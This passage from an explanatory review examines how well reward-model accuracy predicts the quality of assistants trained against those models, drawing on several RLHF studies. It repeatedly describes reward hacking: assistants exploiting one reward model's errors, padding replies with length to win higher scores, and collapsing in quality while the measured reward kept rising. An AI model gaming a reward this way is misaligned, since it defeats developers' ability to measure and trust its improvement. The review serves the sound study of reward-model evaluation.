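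After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the assistant's own replies. The negative correlation may not hold in general, since it comes from six reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow. The average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A wide spread doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Among four public reward models the researchers tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. Which reward model worked best also depended on the assistant. Xie and colleagues also use too little spread to explain why their most accurate probe was a poor reward.

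### Training against half of the data

Bai and colleagues tested whether their reward models stay accurate when an assistant is trained against them. They split the comparisons from the base and rejection-sampling batches into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained an assistant against the first model and used the second to score the same replies. Exploiting mistakes that only the first model made should not raise the second model's scores.

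The two reward models' scores agreed closely until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that they diverged, and the one used for training gave the higher average score. Part of the apparent progress was therefore specific to that reward model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

This experiment probably understates the problem. Both halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers, so both reward models could have learned to give broken links high scores. An assistant that invented more links would then have scored better on both. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way.

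Asking people which reply they prefer is a stricter test. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one reply scores two points higher than another on the reward model, people should prefer it 88% of the time. When crowdworkers compared versions of the assistant from different stages of training, the assistant had improved considerably, but its win rates did not match those predicted from the reward model's scores.

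Collecting new comparisons of the trained assistant's replies helped. The researchers trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch and another on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The same remedy had worked for the robots that exploited their success classifiers.

### Reward models with the same accuracy and different results

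*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the assistant it produces. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured this gap in an early controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn played the part of true human preference, and the other nine were imperfect substitutes for it. The measure of success was:

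(true reward after training on the substitute − true reward at the start) / (true reward after training on the real thing − true reward at the start)

If training on the real thing adds 2.0 points and training on the substitute adds 1.2, the result is 0.6.

Accuracy had a rank correlation with this measure of 0.75 for best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several replies, and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. More accurate reward models were better on average, but more than half of the variation in the PPO results came from factors other than accuracy. Calibration error had much weaker correlations, at 0.17 and 0.06. Testing on five replies per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly.

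Wen and colleagues compared these results with the simplest model of an imperfect reward, in which each score is the true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed and d is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality, then:

pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π

When training raises the score by one point, true quality rises by d points on average. At 75% accuracy, d is 0.5, so half of the apparent gain is real. At 62%, only about 14% is real. In this model, true quality always rises with the score, but in some of the experiments it fell as optimisation became stronger. Errors in real reward models aren't independent noise, and two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different errors.

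In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply, then used each to train the same assistant.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
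| Assistant's quality after training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the collapse. Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to correct choices made for the wrong reasons. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. An assistant trained on that judgement would learn to write bullet points.

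The measure of unsound reasons may partly capture similarity to Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether other models' reasons matched them. Gemini's own rate of unsound reasons was by far the lowest in the study, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3. The collapse doesn't depend on this measure.

Most outcome classifiers don't give reasons, but a developer can build test pairs in which the intended quality favors one reply and a superficial feature favors the other. A classifier that only detects the word "pharmacist" would fail such a test. Length is an obvious feature to include. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that an assistant exploited a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer replies, while reply length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. It also found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily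 lead to a better assistant.

### Errors that help and errors that harm

A wrong score can speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which replies become more likely during reinforcement learning and sorts errors by their effect.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is below the assistant's average score at the start | Usually benign, unless the reply is the best one |
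| A wrong score for a reply that the assistant almost never writes | Benign |
| A low score for a mediocre reply that is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial |
| A higher score for a bad reply than for the best one | Harmful, because the assistant can learn to write the bad reply |
| A middling score for a bad reply that is more common than the best one | Harmful, because progress can stall |

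The beneficial case is surprising. Suppose an assistant answering the ibuprofen question gives the specific warning 1% of the time, says only "ask a pharmacist" 29% of the time and gives the false reassurance 70% of the time. The true values of these replies are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is about −0.46. The formula for the push implies that training initially favours the pharmacist reply 25 times as strongly as the warning, because the assistant writes that reply much more often. As the pharmacist reply takes over, the average approaches 0.8, the warning's advantage over it shrinks to 0.2 and the warning becomes even rarer, so progress almost stops.

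If the classifier wrongly scores the pharmacist reply −1, only the warning scores above average, so the warning becomes more likely from the start. A pair test would penalise this classifier for failing to prefer the pharmacist reply to the false reassurance. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay this error avoids can be arbitrarily long, but their proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt and no overlap between replies. If the mediocre reply and the best reply have enough in common, learning one can help the model learn the other.

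The researchers used this analysis to design a more forgiving measure of accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if the rejected reply scores below the chosen reply *or* below the assistant's average score. If the chosen reply scores 0.2, the rejected reply scores 0.3 and the average is 0.5, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but correct under the new measure, because training will discourage both replies. Other versions gave more weight to replies that the assistant was likely to write.

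To test these measures, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the standard of true quality. The forgiving measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, while the extra weighting didn't consistently help. But all the correlations with improvement were below 0.4, and some were negative. These tests used examples from the same prompts as the training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was "markedly less predictive".

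### Why other studies find that benchmarks work

Several studies reach a more favourable conclusion. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them new requests from real users. On most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues tested over 100 reward models and found a strong correlation between benchmark scores and results with best-of-N sampling. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship for best-of-N on code and mathematics.

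In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine leading reward models each label replies to 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of labels. Unusually, they had people judge the resulting assistants, collecting 12,190 votes from users who didn't know which model they were seeing. The reward models' accuracy on a separate set of human choices was the best predictor of the assistants' final ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with that ranking.

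Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can produce assistants of different quality. On difficult prompts, two reward models matched 59.1% and 59.3% of human choices. The assistant trained with the first was clearly better than the original Llama model, while the one trained with the second was no better than the original.

Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, report the strongest link between a classifier's score and the trained assistant's performance. They trained probes on reward models' activations to detect six qualities, including harmlessness and correctness. For every quality, the probes' accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the assistant's performance.

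| Study | Reward models | Main difference between them | Use of the scores | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of reversed labels | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Share of reversed labels | PPO | 0.61 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 | Amount of training data and starting model | PPO | Above 0.8 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Different public models | DPO | 0.77 |
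| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Different public models | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

The studies conflict partly because they used the scores differently. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the replies, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. In Frick and colleagues' study, the reward models only ranked replies that Llama had already written, so the spread of the scores didn't matter and the assistant couldn't be trained to exploit the reward models' weaknesses. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores and keeps producing new replies.

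The correlations also depend on which reward models are compared. The ten in Wang and colleagues' study differed mainly in how much data they had learned from, and a model with eight times as much data is likely to be better in most respects, so accuracy tracks overall quality. Public reward models also differ in their biases, the spread of their scores and the language models they started from. Malik and colleagues found that an assistant can do much worse after reinforcement learning if its reward model comes from a different family of language models than the assistant. They therefore call their benchmark only a helpful signal for PPO and warn against simply choosing the top scorer. This is closer to Shang and colleagues' conclusion than one would expect from the correlations.

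Chance may explain some of the rest. With nine reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. With 13, the interval around 0.4 runs from about −0.2 to 0.8. Shang and colleagues found low correlations with all four language models, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but all four results come from the same 13 reward models.

### Evidence for a training target

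A classifier that will serve as a reward needs the most evidence, because training favors replies that the classifier overrates. High pair accuracy is a reason to try it, but the best evidence comes from a short training run with the actual assistant, after which people blindly compare replies from before and after the run. During the run, a second classifier trained on different labels can give early warning that the assistant is exploiting the first, and people can label the highest-scoring replies.

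Before the run, the developer can check how widely the scores vary across the assistant's own replies to the same prompt. The developer should also check accuracy on the weakest category of prompts. In Frick and colleagues' study, measures that emphasised each reward model's weaker categories predicted the final ranking slightly better than the average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that an assistant can exploit a weakness in any one area. The developer needs to repeat all of these checks when the assistant changes.

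### Evidence for a filter

Choosing the best of N replies puts much less optimization pressure on a classifier than reinforcement learning does. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the assistant's original behaviour is ln N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N, or about 1.8 for 16 replies, compared with up to about 100 in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Pair accuracy on the assistant's own replies is good evidence that a classifier is fit for best-of-N.

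A filter that blocks replies also needs a threshold, and pair accuracy doesn't show where to set it. Suppose 2% of an assistant's replies are harmful, and the filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the acceptable ones. On pairs with one harmful and one acceptable reply, its decisions have a pair accuracy of 92.5%, counting ties as half correct. Out of 10,000 replies, it lets 20 harmful ones through and blocks 670, of which 180 are harmful and 490, nearly three quarters, are acceptable.

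Whether a classifier is accurate enough to use as a filter depends on how much harm it does by missing harmful replies and by blocking useful ones. To measure how often it makes each mistake, the developer needs labels on individual replies like those the assistant writes, including enough harmful ones. To show with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful replies, the developer needs to test it on about 300 harmful examples and find no misses. A classifier might wrongly score "ask a pharmacist" as badly as false reassurance. That error may speed up an assistant's learning during training, but in a filter it would block useful advice.

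### Evidence for describing data

Classifiers can also measure a dataset, for example by estimating how many of its replies are honest or which of two assistants is more helpful. No model is trained to raise these scores, so none learns to exploit the classifier's errors. Individual mistakes also matter less if they cancel out.

In Frick and colleagues' study, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B matched only 56.6% of individual human choices on difficult prompts. Yet when the researchers used its choices to rank 20 language models, the ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human one, because small advantages add up over hundreds of comparisons per model. The assistant trained with this reward model, however, was no better than before. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the study by Frick, Li and colleagues, suggests judging a reward model by accuracy if it will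 rank individual replies and by rank correlation if it will rank models.

Mistakes don't cancel out when they mostly go in one direction. Suppose an honesty classifier approves 90% of honest replies and 40% of dishonest ones, which gives it a pair accuracy of 75% on pairs with one of each. If half the replies in a dataset are honest, it will report 65%. The developer can correct this if the two approval rates are known:

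true share = (reported share − approval rate for dishonest replies) / (approval rate for honest replies − approval rate for dishonest replies)

Here that gives (0.65 − 0.40)/0.50, or 50%. The approval rates have to come from a labelled random sample of the same dataset, because they may differ in other datasets. For example, if the classifier favours long replies, the replies in a dataset with longer ones will look more honest even when they aren't.
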